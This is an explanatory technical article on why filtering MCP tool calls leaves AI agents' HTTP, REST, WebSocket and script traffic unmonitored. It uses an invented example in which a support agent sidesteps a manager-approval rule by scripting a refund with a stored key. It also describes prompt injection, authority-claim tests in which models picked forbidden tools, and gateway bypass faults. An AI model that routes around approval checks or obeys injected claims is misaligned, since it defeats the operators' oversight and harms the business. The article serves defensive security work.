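# Securing AI agents' network traffic: why filtering tool calls alone leaves HTTP, REST and WebSocket paths open

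## How AI agents reach outside services

An AI agent is a language model, with the software around it, that carries out a task by taking actions. For example, an agent handling a shop's refunds can look up an order, read the courier's tracking page and pay the customer back. To do this, it has to exchange messages with programs on other machines, and a company that runs agents wants to check those messages before they do damage. Many security products check only the structured messages in which an agent asks for a named tool. They miss the traffic created when an agent fetches web pages, calls web services directly or runs programs that open their own connections.

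### The agent's loop

The model only produces text and cannot open a network connection itself. To use an outside service, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the output to the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats this cycle until the model gives a final answer instead of requesting another tool call.

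Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses the example of fixing failing tests. Claude, Anthropic's model, first requests a shell command that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files. In the third turn it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. In the fourth it replies in plain text without a tool call, which ends the loop. Larger jobs can involve dozens of calls, and there is no limit by default. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's command-line agent, the model receives the whole conversation on every pass, including earlier tool results. A web page that the agent fetches early on can therefore still influence what it does many turns later.

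An agent's tools differ a great deal in what they can reach. Bolin's sample list for Codex contains a shell, which runs commands on the user's machine, a planning tool, a web search that OpenAI's interface provides, and a weather tool that the user has added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic's kit also has a built-in shell, web search and page fetcher, and can connect to more tools through MCP. The model calls all of these the same way, by name and arguments. The weather tool does only one thing, but a shell command can start any program on the machine, and that program can contact whatever the machine's network settings permit. When Bolin wrote in January 2026, Codex's sandbox, which limits file and network access, applied only to its own shell, and MCP servers had to supply their own protections.

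### HTTP, REST, WebSocket, TLS and proxies

Most of an agent's outside traffic uses HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. A client sends a request with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), an address, header lines and often a body of data. The server returns a response with a status code and usually a body. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines the protocol as stateless, which means that a server can interpret each request without reference to earlier ones.

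REST began as a design style in which each thing a service manages has its own address and clients act on it with HTTP's standard methods. A payment service might create a refund when it receives a POST to `/refunds`, and return the details of refund 81 when it receives a GET for `/refunds/81`. Everyday usage is looser. An API is an interface that one program offers to others, and guidance from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, lists "REST APIs" and "HTTP APIs" as names for the same practice.

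WebSocket is for programs that need a continuing exchange, such as a chat window or a live price feed. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) specifies an opening handshake followed by messages in both directions. The handshake looks like an HTTP request but the later messages don't, which causes problems for inspection tools designed for one request and one response.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts a connection and lets the client use a certificate to check that it has reached the intended server. HTTP sent over TLS is called HTTPS. An observer along the route can't read the request, but can usually tell which server the client contacted and roughly how much data passed.

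A proxy is a program that receives a client's requests and can log them, refuse them or forward them towards their destination. When the client uses TLS, an ordinary proxy can see the destination but relays the content encrypted. It can read the content only if the client trusts it to decrypt the connection. Egress is traffic that leaves an environment, and an egress proxy is a proxy outside the agent's control that this traffic must pass through.

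### MCP and its two transports

Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. By the following spring, when Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) ran their measurements for *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, one public directory listed more than 13,000 MCP servers. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to how many agents use the protocol, but it helps explain why security vendors started with MCP.

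The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with. It holds the conversation, sets permissions and communicates with the model. The host runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. The server, or tool server, carries out the requests it receives. It may be a small program on the same machine as the host or a remote service.

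Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a procedure, using JSON, a text format for named values. Each request carries an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the reply carries the same identifier with a result or an error. The two most important methods here are `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The client sends `tools/list` to get the name, description and argument schema of each tool on the server, and the host passes these to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the host feeds the result back into the loop.

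The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own judgment. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol prescribes no particular way of asking the user for approval.

How a tool server carries out a call is mostly up to the server. It often calls the API of an underlying service on the client's behalf, as Ding and colleagues explain. One tool call can then involve both an MCP message from the client to the tool server and an ordinary web request from the tool server to the outside service. MCP sets the format of the message but does not govern the web request.

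An AI agent's client and a tool server can exchange messages over either of two standard transports, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives messages the same meaning on both. One transport, standard input/output (stdio), is for local servers and uses the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) rules, the client starts the tool server as a subprocess, writes one JSON-RPC message per line to its input and reads the replies from its output. These messages don't travel over the network, so a device that monitors network traffic can't inspect them.

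The other transport is Streamable HTTP, which suits remote servers. The tool server runs as an independent process. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules, the client sends every message as its own HTTP POST to a single address, with headers that repeat the method and tool name for gateways. The server answers with one JSON object or with a stream of events that ends in the result. On the network these are ordinary web requests, which an inspection tool recognises as MCP by their format. Developers may also build their own transports over any channel that can carry messages both ways.

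### One refund, sent two ways

Later sections return to this invented example. An online shop runs a support agent that reads customers' messages and has a web-fetch tool, a shell, and an MCP tool called `create_refund`. The shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $50. To enforce this, a filter between the agent and the tool server reads MCP messages and holds larger refunds until a manager approves them. The payment company is a separate firm that does not know about the $50 rule and pays any refund request that includes the shop's key. A copy of the key is in a settings file on the agent's machine because some of the shop's reporting scripts need it.

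A customer asks for $500 back. The agent calls the tool, and the client sends this message (without the version details that a real one carries):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
      "amount_usd": 500
    }
  }
}
```

The filter finds the tool's name and the amount where it expects them, and holds the call.

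Now suppose that the agent writes a short script instead and runs it in the shell. The script reads the key from the settings file and sends a REST request straight to the payment company:

```http
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer SHOP_KEY
Content-Type: application/json

{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 500}
```

The payment company pays the refund. The filter did not hold it because no MCP message mentioned a refund. The agent did make a tool call to start the script, but that call went to the built-in shell and may have contained only a file name.

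If a manager had approved the first version, the tool server would have sent the payment company a POST much like the script's, and the two refunds would look the same to the payment company. The shop's $50 rule applies only to refunds made through tool calls, so it doesn't stop the script.

Leaving the key where the script could read it was a mistake, but a common one. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of how it secures agents in its automation service, describes a starting point in which keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. Removing the key would stop this script, but not requests that need no key, such as an upload of customer records to a stranger's server.

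The example doesn't require a malicious or even unusual agent either. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes a general move towards agents that write and run throwaway scripts to complete tasks. A denied tool call can also lead an agent to use a script. Anthropic's documentation states that when the software denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. The different approach is often what the user would want, and in the shop it might be the script. GitHub's engineers, who have watched agents work within GitHub's restrictions, describe them as "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means".

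### What the shop is trying to protect

The shop wants to keep private data inside, including customers' addresses, order histories, keys and passwords. A leak can be a file upload or a few words in a public comment. GitHub gives the agent no keys and has separate trusted programs hold them instead. Its engineers admit that this makes the agent somewhat less useful, since coding agents need broad access to the machine's tools and files.

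The shop also wants to stop actions that nobody authorized. Keeping keys from the agent isn't enough, because it can still misuse the tools it legitimately has. To limit such misuse, GitHub's system holds an agent's changes to a repository until the agent has finished, then checks them against limits the workflow's author has set, such as at most three proposed code changes per run. The shop's policy relies on the more familiar method, approval by a person. NVIDIA's security team warns that people who face constant approval requests get used to approving them unread, though the shop's $50 threshold at least keeps the number of requests small.

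The MCP log also gives an incomplete record. After the scripted refund, the shop's account is $500 short, but its MCP log shows either a $500 request that no manager approved or no request at all. An investigator with only that log would struggle to explain the missing money. GitHub keeps logs at several boundaries for this reason: the firewall records network destinations, another proxy records exchanges with the model, and the MCP gateway records tool calls.

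### Prompt injection

All of these aims are harder to meet because of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction from its user. The agent's loop creates this weakness because it passes the user's request, web pages and tool results to the model as text in one long input, and the model can't reliably tell a command from text that only looks like one. NVIDIA's team calls the attack indirect when an adversary plants the text in content that the agent will later read, such as code repositories, configuration files and the replies of MCP servers. In the shop, a customer could write a message that falsely tells the agent a manager has already approved the refund. A well-trained model may ignore this, but GitHub's engineers chose not to rely on that. They assume in their threat model that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels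 it legitimately has.

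## What a tool-protocol filter reads and decides

A tool-protocol filter sits between the agent's MCP client and the tool servers. It reads each message and forwards, changes or refuses it. The shop's $50 rule applies only to calls to `create_refund`, but a filter can also act earlier, when the client asks which tools exist, and later, when the tool server responds.

### Listing the tools

The client first sends `tools/list`. The filter forwards this request to the tool server and removes from the reply any tools that this agent may not use, so they never reach the model. According to *MCP authorization* in the agentgateway manual, this open-source gateway for agent traffic automatically removes any tool its rules forbid. Red Hat (2025) describes a variant in which one component writes the caller's permitted tools into a signed token, and a second component checks the signature and cuts the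 list to match.

Hiding a tool doesn't stop anyone from calling it. A tool's name is only text in a message, and a model can invent one or pick it up from something it has read, so the filter has to check again when the call arrives. In a walkthrough by Learn Cloud Native (2026), agentgateway shows the client a single tool, and a hand-written call to a hidden one still has to pass the gateway's policy. The walkthrough describes this second check as the security boundary, and the shorter list as a way to keep unavailable tools out of the model's input. By default, agentgateway allows access to every tool, so someone has to write rules to restrict it.

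The model also uses each tool's description to choose what to call, so whoever controls a tool server can add text to the model's input. If the description of `create_refund` claimed that managers had already approved all refunds, the model might act as if that were true. To catch this, the shop could keep a staff-reviewed copy of each description and argument schema, and have the filter withhold any tool whose text has changed. A person would still have to review each change, because some will be harmless corrections.

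Caching makes a tampered tool description more harmful. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires servers to state how long a tool list stays fresh and whether different users may share a cached copy. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, notes that a bad description in a shared cache reaches every client until the copy expires. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the revision also asks servers to return tools in a fixed order to improve caching. A fixed order also makes it easier to compare the current list with the approved one.

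### Checking the call

When the model chooses a tool, the client sends `tools/call`, and the filter has to establish who is calling. The client fills in its own name in the message, so a gateway relies instead on a token issued by a login service. This is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the caller is and what roles it has. The gateway verifies the signature and can then apply rules such as "only administrators may use the tools on this server". The token identifies the agent or its operator, so it is still valid when a customer's message has misled the shop's support agent.

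The tool's name is easy to check because MCP always puts it in the same field. Arguments are harder to check, and products differ in how they handle them. Agentgateway's MCP rules can refer to the caller, the tool's name and the server it runs on, but not to the arguments, which become available only after the call has finished, for use in logs. Such a rule could permit or ban `create_refund`, but it couldn't treat a $5 refund differently from a $500 one.

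agentgateway offers ways around this. Its *Variables and functions* page lists a function that parses the raw request body as JSON, so a general HTTP rule can read `amount_usd`. The gateway can also hand the decision to another program. Cerbos, a vendor of authorization software, describes a setup in which agentgateway sends it the request body, so its decision can depend on the message as well as the path and headers. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* distinguishes request policies, which use HTTP headers, from content policies, which inspect the payload. A buyer who hears that a gateway "authorizes tool calls" should ask which kind of check it means.

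The shop wants to hold a large refund until a manager has reviewed it, but a policy engine usually returns only allow or deny. The shop's filter could refuse any refund above $50 unless it finds a recorded approval. That record should include the order and the exact amount. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a $60 refund and then issue one for $500.

### The result and the log

The tool server's reply passes back through the filter on its way to the model. It may contain private data the agent doesn't need to see, or planted instructions, for example in a note a customer attached to an order. Google's gateway can send outgoing tool calls and their responses to Model Armor, a content-screening service. Google Cloud recommends this alongside a separate check of the agent's identity. Scanning a result for secrets works much as it does for web traffic.

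A result scan runs after the tool has acted, so it can keep text from the model but cannot stop the action. By the time the filter reads "refund paid", for example, the payment company has already paid the refund. A tool server may also stream its answer as a series of events, and the agentgateway documentation warns that checks on the body of a streamed response can give inconsistent results.

The filter can log the caller, the tool, the arguments, the result and its own decision. This log often contains customers' data, so the shop has to protect it too. The July revision also standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that follows one piece of work from program to program. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release candidate announcement, a trace can now run from the host application through the tool server to whatever that server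 calls next. If the tool server passes the identifier along, the shop could match an approved tool call with the payment request that followed. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, a vendor's article, sensibly adds that something other than the agent has to write the log.

### What the filter knows about the $500 refund

When the agent calls `create_refund`, the filter identifies the caller from the token as the shop's support agent, and it can check whether a manager has approved the refund for this order and amount.

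A plain web proxy between the tool server and the payment company can't distinguish a $5 refund from a $500 one, because TLS encrypts the request. If the proxy can decrypt the traffic, it can read a POST to `/v1/refunds` with the amount in the body and could enforce a $50 limit. But the request identifies the sender only by the shop's key, which the reporting scripts also use. It doesn't show which agent requested the refund or whether a manager approved it.

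The proxy would also need separate rules for every web service the shop uses, since each has its own addresses and field names. MCP saves some of this work by putting the tool's name and arguments in the same place for every tool, but the arguments still vary. One tool might call the amount `amount_usd` and another `value`, so the shop needs a rule for each.

Even on this route, the filter checks the refund amount that the agent requested but not the amount that the tool server sends to the payment company.

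### Telling the model instead of filtering

A shop could instead write the rule into the model's instructions. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared the two approaches using 507 tool definitions modelled on real services and 200 tasks written to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its job. Some tasks asked for the forbidden action outright, while others only implied it, claimed special authority or led up to it with a harmless first request. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer asks an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund.

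Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received a list of between 71 and 182 tools, permitted and forbidden, with no guidance. In the second, it received the same list, plus an instruction that named the permitted tools and prohibited the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

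| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written allowlist helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist instruction, and another might work better. Still, an operator relying on it would have had no obvious way to predict which model would follow it.

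The percentages probably overstate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The tasks were adversarial by design, and the settings forced the model to call a tool every time. Uppala also ran a test without this constraint, using 100 different requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Given the written allowlist, Haiku called no tool in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining calls went to forbidden tools, but Haiku's result suggests that the forced choice accounts for much of its 11.5%. All three models are also small by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

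The 0% in the last column was guaranteed, because the models had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools. Uppala acknowledges that the result holds "by construction". It holds for any model, but only for calls that reach the proxy, and an agent with a shell and a key can act without making such a call. Uppala also assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool descriptions or stolen the key that signs the agents' tokens, and does not cover agents that delegate work to other agents with broader permissions.

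Uppala's proxy also could not cap the shop's refunds, because it grants access by category, such as payments or analytics, without checking amounts. The support agent needs `create_refund`, so the proxy would offer the agent this tool and forward a call to refund $500.

Filtering also changed how well the models did permitted work. On 140 ordinary requests where the models chose tools freely, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written allowlist to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's stayed below 20% with both. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls the models attempted. Uppala attributes the differences to the different sets of tools the models could see, so a shorter list doesn't reliably make a model better at picking from it.

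The paper's figure of under 2 milliseconds of proxy overhead per request holds for the median, 1.523 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred took more than 4.4. Uppala measured 1,000 requests for a tool list on a single machine, and a database lookup took most of the time. Even the slow cases are negligible compared with a model's response time, which the paper puts at half a second or more. The measurements don't cover a filter that reads long arguments and results, which requires more processing.

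### The MCP revision of 28 July 2026

Until that summer, HTTP equipment without MCP support could detect very little about a tool call. The client began with an `initialize` request, and the server could assign a session identifier that later requests had to carry. Every operation then went to one address, with the details in the JSON body. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway had to parse that body to determine whether the client was listing tools or using one. Many load balancers and rate limiters can't parse the body.

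The revision abolished both the opening handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client details and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The specification for Streamable HTTP also requires the client to copy the method into a header called `Mcp-Method` and, for a tool call, the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`. For the $500 refund, the MCP headers now look like this:

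```http
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
```

The JSON body follows as before. Equipment that reads only headers can now send refund calls to a particular server or limit them to ten a minute.

A header value copied from the request body may not match the original. For example, a client could label a request as a harmless lookup in the header and ask for a refund in the body. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and the error `HeaderMismatch`, code -32020. The server must also reject a request that is missing a mandatory header.

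This check happens at the tool server, after a gateway that reads only headers has made its decision. The gateway therefore relies on the server to do the check, and servers built for earlier versions of MCP are not required to do it. The specification advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to check `MCP-Protocol-Version` first and reject requests that give an older version or none. Körbächer warns that without this step, a client using the November 2025 version can get past the header rules. A smaller problem Körbächer describes is that clients encode values containing accented letters or other unusual characters, so a rule that compares these values without decoding them will miss them.

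The headers above do not contain the refund amount. A tool server may mark individual arguments that clients must then copy into further headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The rules exclude the general `number` type, so to copy the amount of a $49.99 refund as a number, the shop would have to express it in cents. A server also cannot mark values inside a list, such as the separate items of a combined refund. These headers exist only on the HTTP transport, so a local tool server that exchanges messages over stdio has none.

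The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers also notes that a model or a malicious client may have influenced the argument values copied into them, and it forbids gateways and servers to treat those values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. If a header names a customer account, for instance, the server must verify separately that the caller may use it. The project's July announcement was less cautious, saying that gateways can now "route and authorize on headers directly".

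Tigera says a gateway can safely refuse a request based on its headers alone, but should read the body before allowing a sensitive operation. Refusing is safe because, if the headers name a forbidden tool, either the request is forbidden or the headers are false and the server would have rejected it anyway. Tigera sells a gateway that authorizes agents' requests, so the advice suits its business, but the shop's case supports it. The header `Mcp-Name: create_refund` is enough to block or count all refunds, but the gateway has to read the body to tell whether a refund is for $40 or $500.

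Now that the protocol no longer has sessions, a filter can also read some information that sessions used to hold. To remember something between calls, a server can return an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The model can see this identifier, and an attacker who has influenced the model may also be able to see it. Körbächer recommends that servers check on every call whether the caller has a right to use the identifier.

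Confirmation requests have also changed. When a refund needs the user's confirmation, the tool server now returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The filter therefore receives two calls for one refund and should check the amount in both.

### Three faults in one gateway

A filter that reads request bodies can still misjudge a request if the tool server ends up with a different version of it. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines this problem in one product, agentgateway. Guan leads security at Wyze Labs, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the agentgateway project, published the article. It sets out three "contracts", or properties a gateway must preserve, each of which agentgateway had at some point broken and then repaired.

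The first is that arguments stay in their intended fields. Some gateways let an MCP client use an existing web API by turning the tool's arguments into parts of an HTTP request, such as its path, query string and headers. Earlier research on four gateway projects, including agentgateway, found that an argument could alter parts of the request beyond its own value. In the shop's case, a manager could approve one refund and the payment company could receive a request for something else. Since version 0.12.0, agentgateway has encoded the values it puts into paths and queries, so that special characters are treated as ordinary text. It accepts only the headers that the API's schema declares, and arguments can't overwrite protected or existing ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists the fault's severity as 4.9, or medium.

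Guan's second contract is that a policy can tell whether it saw the complete request. Gateways limit how much of a request body they hold in memory, because a very large body could exhaust it. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave its rules only the first part of an oversized body, with no sign that anything was missing, and then forwarded the whole body. Version 1.4.0 provides `request.body` only when the complete body fits within the limit. Rules that need only the beginning can use a separate field, `request.bodyPrefix`.

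With this fix, the gateway can't evaluate a rule that refers to a body that isn't available. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* explains that such a rule counts as false, and a deny rule blocks a request only when it is true. Suppose the shop's only rule is "deny refunds above $50". If a request is too large to read, the rule counts as false and the gateway lets the request through, so the rule fails open. If the shop instead writes "require the refund to be $50 or less", the requirement counts as false and the gateway refuses the request, so the rule fails closed. Every request has to satisfy every requirement, so a carelessly written one would also block requests that have no refund amount, such as a request to list tools.

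Other products handle oversized bodies differently. Cloudflare gives its firewall rules a shortened body and sets a `truncated` field to true, which protects only customers whose rules check that field. The limit is 128 KB on its enterprise plan. Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering* describes a stricter setting that refuses oversized requests with the status "Payload Too Large". This would not disrupt the shop's refund calls, which need a few hundred bytes, but it would cause problems for a tool that uploads customers' photographs of damaged goods.

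The third contract concerns sessions. Under the earlier protocol, agentgateway could reuse a session without checking that it belonged to the server selected for the current request, and so apply one route's permissions to a call that went to another route's server. The project rated the fault high severity (8.1). Version 1.4.0 stores the chosen server group with each session, compares it with the group selected for each later request and rejects a mismatch. The July 2026 revision has no protocol sessions, but agentgateway still needs the check for clients that use the earlier protocol. Guan adds that neither version of MCP removes the risks in translating arguments or inspecting bodies.

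## Traffic that a tool-protocol filter does not see

The fixes Guan describes make a filter more reliable for the messages that reach it, but they don't help with connections that involve no MCP message, such as the shop's scripted refund. An agent can cause such connections in several ways. These differ in which program opens the connection and what record the connection leaves.

### Web fetches and link previews

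Many agents have a built-in tool for reading web pages, which the agent's own software runs without a tool server. When the shop's support agent reads the courier's tracking page this way, the MCP filter records nothing. The agent's software can log the address and the text returned, but the filter cannot refuse the request or remove anything from the reply.

Web requests don't always leave from the agent's machine. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs and matched it to the agents' logs. In one example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes a web search to the service that runs the model, but when it fetches a page, it looks up the site's address and downloads the page itself. A company that monitors its own network could therefore see where a fetch went, but not where a search went.

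*Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, one user's analysis of the agent's decrypted traffic, also found that fetches go straight from the user's machine to the site. The fetch tool can therefore reach anything the machine can, including internal services that outsiders can't. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each fetch.

Fetch tools often have their own checks. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), Claude Code first checks with an Anthropic service that the domain is allowed. If the page redirects to another host, the model has to make a new call to follow it. Docker documents a fetch tool with lists of allowed and blocked domains. The shop would have to maintain such lists separately from its MCP rules, and the lists wouldn't stop a shell command from requesting a blocked page.

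A link preview can expose private data without a tool call, because the link's address can contain that data. When the agent's reply includes a link, the chat application fetches the linked page to show its title and picture. The connection comes from the customer's device or the messaging company's server, possibly after the agent has finished. The filter has no record of it, and the agent's log contains only the text of the reply.

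### Commands, REST calls and scripts

An agent with a shell can also use a command-line client made for one service, such as `gh` for GitHub or `aws` for Amazon's cloud. The client opens the connection, usually with a key that it stored when the user logged in. The agent can call a REST API directly with `curl`, which sends an HTTP request to any address. Or it can write a script, and the program that runs the script, such as Python or Node.js, opens the connection. None of these requests pass through the MCP filter, so it cannot record them or check their destination, key or body.

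An agent can also make direct REST calls without a shell. A developer might build the shop's refund tool into the agent's own program instead of putting it on an MCP server. The model would still request `create_refund` with an amount, but the agent's program would send the web request itself, bypassing the MCP filter. Only the program would have a complete record of the tool call. The shop could fix this by moving the tool to an MCP server or by applying the $50 rule inside the agent's program.

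When an agent uses a shell, even its own software may record very little. The software gives the model a single tool, often named Bash, that accepts a line of text. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one such tool, which returns an exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and any text the command printed. According to the description, the tool doesn't track which files the command touched, and its result has no field for network connections. If a script pays a refund and prints "done", the software records the command, an exit code of 0 and the word "done", but not the network connection the script used.

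In *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does*, Fishner argues against relying on MCP gateways. He writes for OneCLI, which sells a network proxy. In his example, an agent merges a code change with `gh`, requests a refund with `curl` and runs a Python script it has just written. He argues that the agent's software records each of these only as "ran a shell command" and can't identify the service contacted, the key used or the data sent.

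A scanner that reads shell commands could recognise the `curl` and `gh` commands, because a `curl` command normally includes the address and `gh` contacts GitHub. An MCP filter couldn't, because the built-in shell doesn't use MCP. The script is harder to recognise, since the command that runs it may contain only a file name. The agent's log may include the script's text from when the agent wrote it, but a scanner would have to connect the two entries and work out what the code will do with values it obtains only when it runs.

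A single permission rule can also cover very different commands. Anthropic's Claude Code lets operators write a rule for a whole tool or for particular uses of it. The rule `Bash(*)` matches every shell command, so an operator who allows it allows all three of Fishner's examples.

Agents often write and run scripts. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 153,496 commands that agents ran on a machine. Of these, 29.2% wrote a file with `cat` and another 21.2% ran Python. The runs were used as training data, so they may not resemble customers' work, and many of the scripts probably never used the network.

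### WebSocket connections

A script, a browser or the agent's own program can also open a WebSocket connection. The MCP filter doesn't record this traffic either, and if the agent used a shell, the agent's software records only the command that started the program. If the payment company accepted refund requests over a WebSocket, a log of new connections would have one entry no matter how many refunds the script requested.

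Developers can also send MCP messages over a WebSocket as a custom transport. A filter that supports only the two standard transports would miss those tool calls.

### Requests that a tool server makes after an approved call

After an approved `create_refund` call, the tool server opens its own connection to the payment company. The filter records the tool, arguments and result, but not which services the server contacted, what it sent them or what they replied. If another company runs the tool server, the connection starts on that company's network, where the shop's proxy can't inspect it.

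A programming mistake in the server can make this worse, because data in an acceptable-looking call may trigger an operation that nobody approved. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, looked for such mistakes with a scanner that reads a server's source code without running it. The scanner finds the code behind each MCP tool and traces data from the call's arguments to sensitive operations, such as shell commands, database queries and outbound requests. It also traces outside content, such as a downloaded page, to the results that the server returns. It detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four existing scanners detected 11.

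Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 public repositories of MCP servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. It flagged 549 groups of possible flaws in 424 servers. They reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the repositories. Of the 118 flaws, 111 could lead to code execution and five to unsafe database queries. The other two allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

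The study found few flaws in web requests themselves, but an attacker who can run code on a tool server can usually open connections from it too. One of the servers, which looks up published security reports, fetched each report from a website and ran part of the reply as code. An MCP filter would have recorded an ordinary lookup, and the code would have run before any result reached the filter. The fix is to parse the reply as data instead of running it.

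These are flaws in source code, and the study doesn't show whether anyone has exploited them or how many companies run the 87 servers. The true number of flawed servers may be higher, because the tool misses some ways of connecting a call to its code and the researchers applied a strict standard before confirming a flaw. They also assumed that developers were honest, so the count excludes deliberately malicious servers.

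Their rejected candidates are also useful to a defender. In the first round of review they rejected 216 groups, 122 of them because the caller's input did not control where the request went. The shop's refund server is similar because it needs to contact only the payment company. An operator who runs such a server can restrict its network access to that one destination.

### One coding-agent run, process by process

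*Securing GitHub Copilot in GitHub Actions with Harden-Runner* (Kurmi, 2025) traces which process opened which connection during a real run of GitHub's Copilot agent. StepSecurity, which published the article, sells the monitor that recorded the trace. The agent ran on a temporary machine in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and had to write a Python program that creates an image containing text and then reads the text back. The table lists the connections Kurmi describes, with their process IDs.

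| Process | Connected to | Purpose | MCP messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js (2507) | api.github.copilot.com | Connecting to an MCP server | Yes |
| Node.js (2521) | registry.npmjs.org | Downloading packages for MCP servers | No |
| git-remote-http (3767) | github.com | Synchronising the repository | No |
| Node.js (3741) | api.github.copilot.com | Listing models, sending session logs | No |
| http (3878, 3883) | packages.microsoft.com, azure.archive.ubuntu.com | Downloading system packages | No |
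| padawan-fw (3709 and others) | pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and others | Downloading Python and system packages | No |
| curl (5834) | api.github.copilot.com | Final step, during clean-up | No |

An MCP filter could have read only the traffic in the first row. Process 2521 was also part of the MCP set-up, but its downloads of ten software packages were ordinary web traffic. One package was `ws`, a WebSocket library, though Kurmi reports no WebSocket connection.

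Some of Kurmi's interpretations are doubtful. He takes a request to `git-upload-pack` as a sign that the agent was preparing code changes. In Git's protocol, that service sends data from the server to the client, so the agent was downloading. Kurmi also describes `padawan-fw` as Copilot's execution framework, but the "fw" could stand for firewall. The trace shows a separate Python process installing packages while `padawan-fw` held the connections, so `padawan-fw` may have been relaying traffic for other programs. In that case, the trace attributes the connections to the relay instead of the program that requested the package.

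Every destination was a legitimate service that the job needed. The trace shows that an ordinary task can create a lot of traffic outside MCP, but it covers one run from July 2025 and doesn't include the amount of data on each connection. StepSecurity also advertises that its monitor can show which prompt led to which operation, but the published example links connections only to processes and stages of the job. An investigator would still have to compare it with the agent's own log.

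Companies can collect similar records on staff computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how Sysmon, a Windows logging program, records new processes and network connections and, if the operator enables it, which process looked up which domain name. These continuous logs can catch agents that run too briefly for a periodic scan to find. Logs from the computer itself miss agents inside virtual machines and containers, and agents that run entirely in the cloud.

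### A firewall with the opposite gap

GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall that limits internet access by default. It allows the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub and a recommended list of mostly software download sites. When it blocks a request, a warning on the agent's proposed code change shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. An MCP filter could not report that much about a shell command.

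However, the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, according to GitHub's documentation in both April and late August 2026. It doesn't apply to MCP servers, or to processes started by the setup steps that prepare the machine for the agent. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that customers shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

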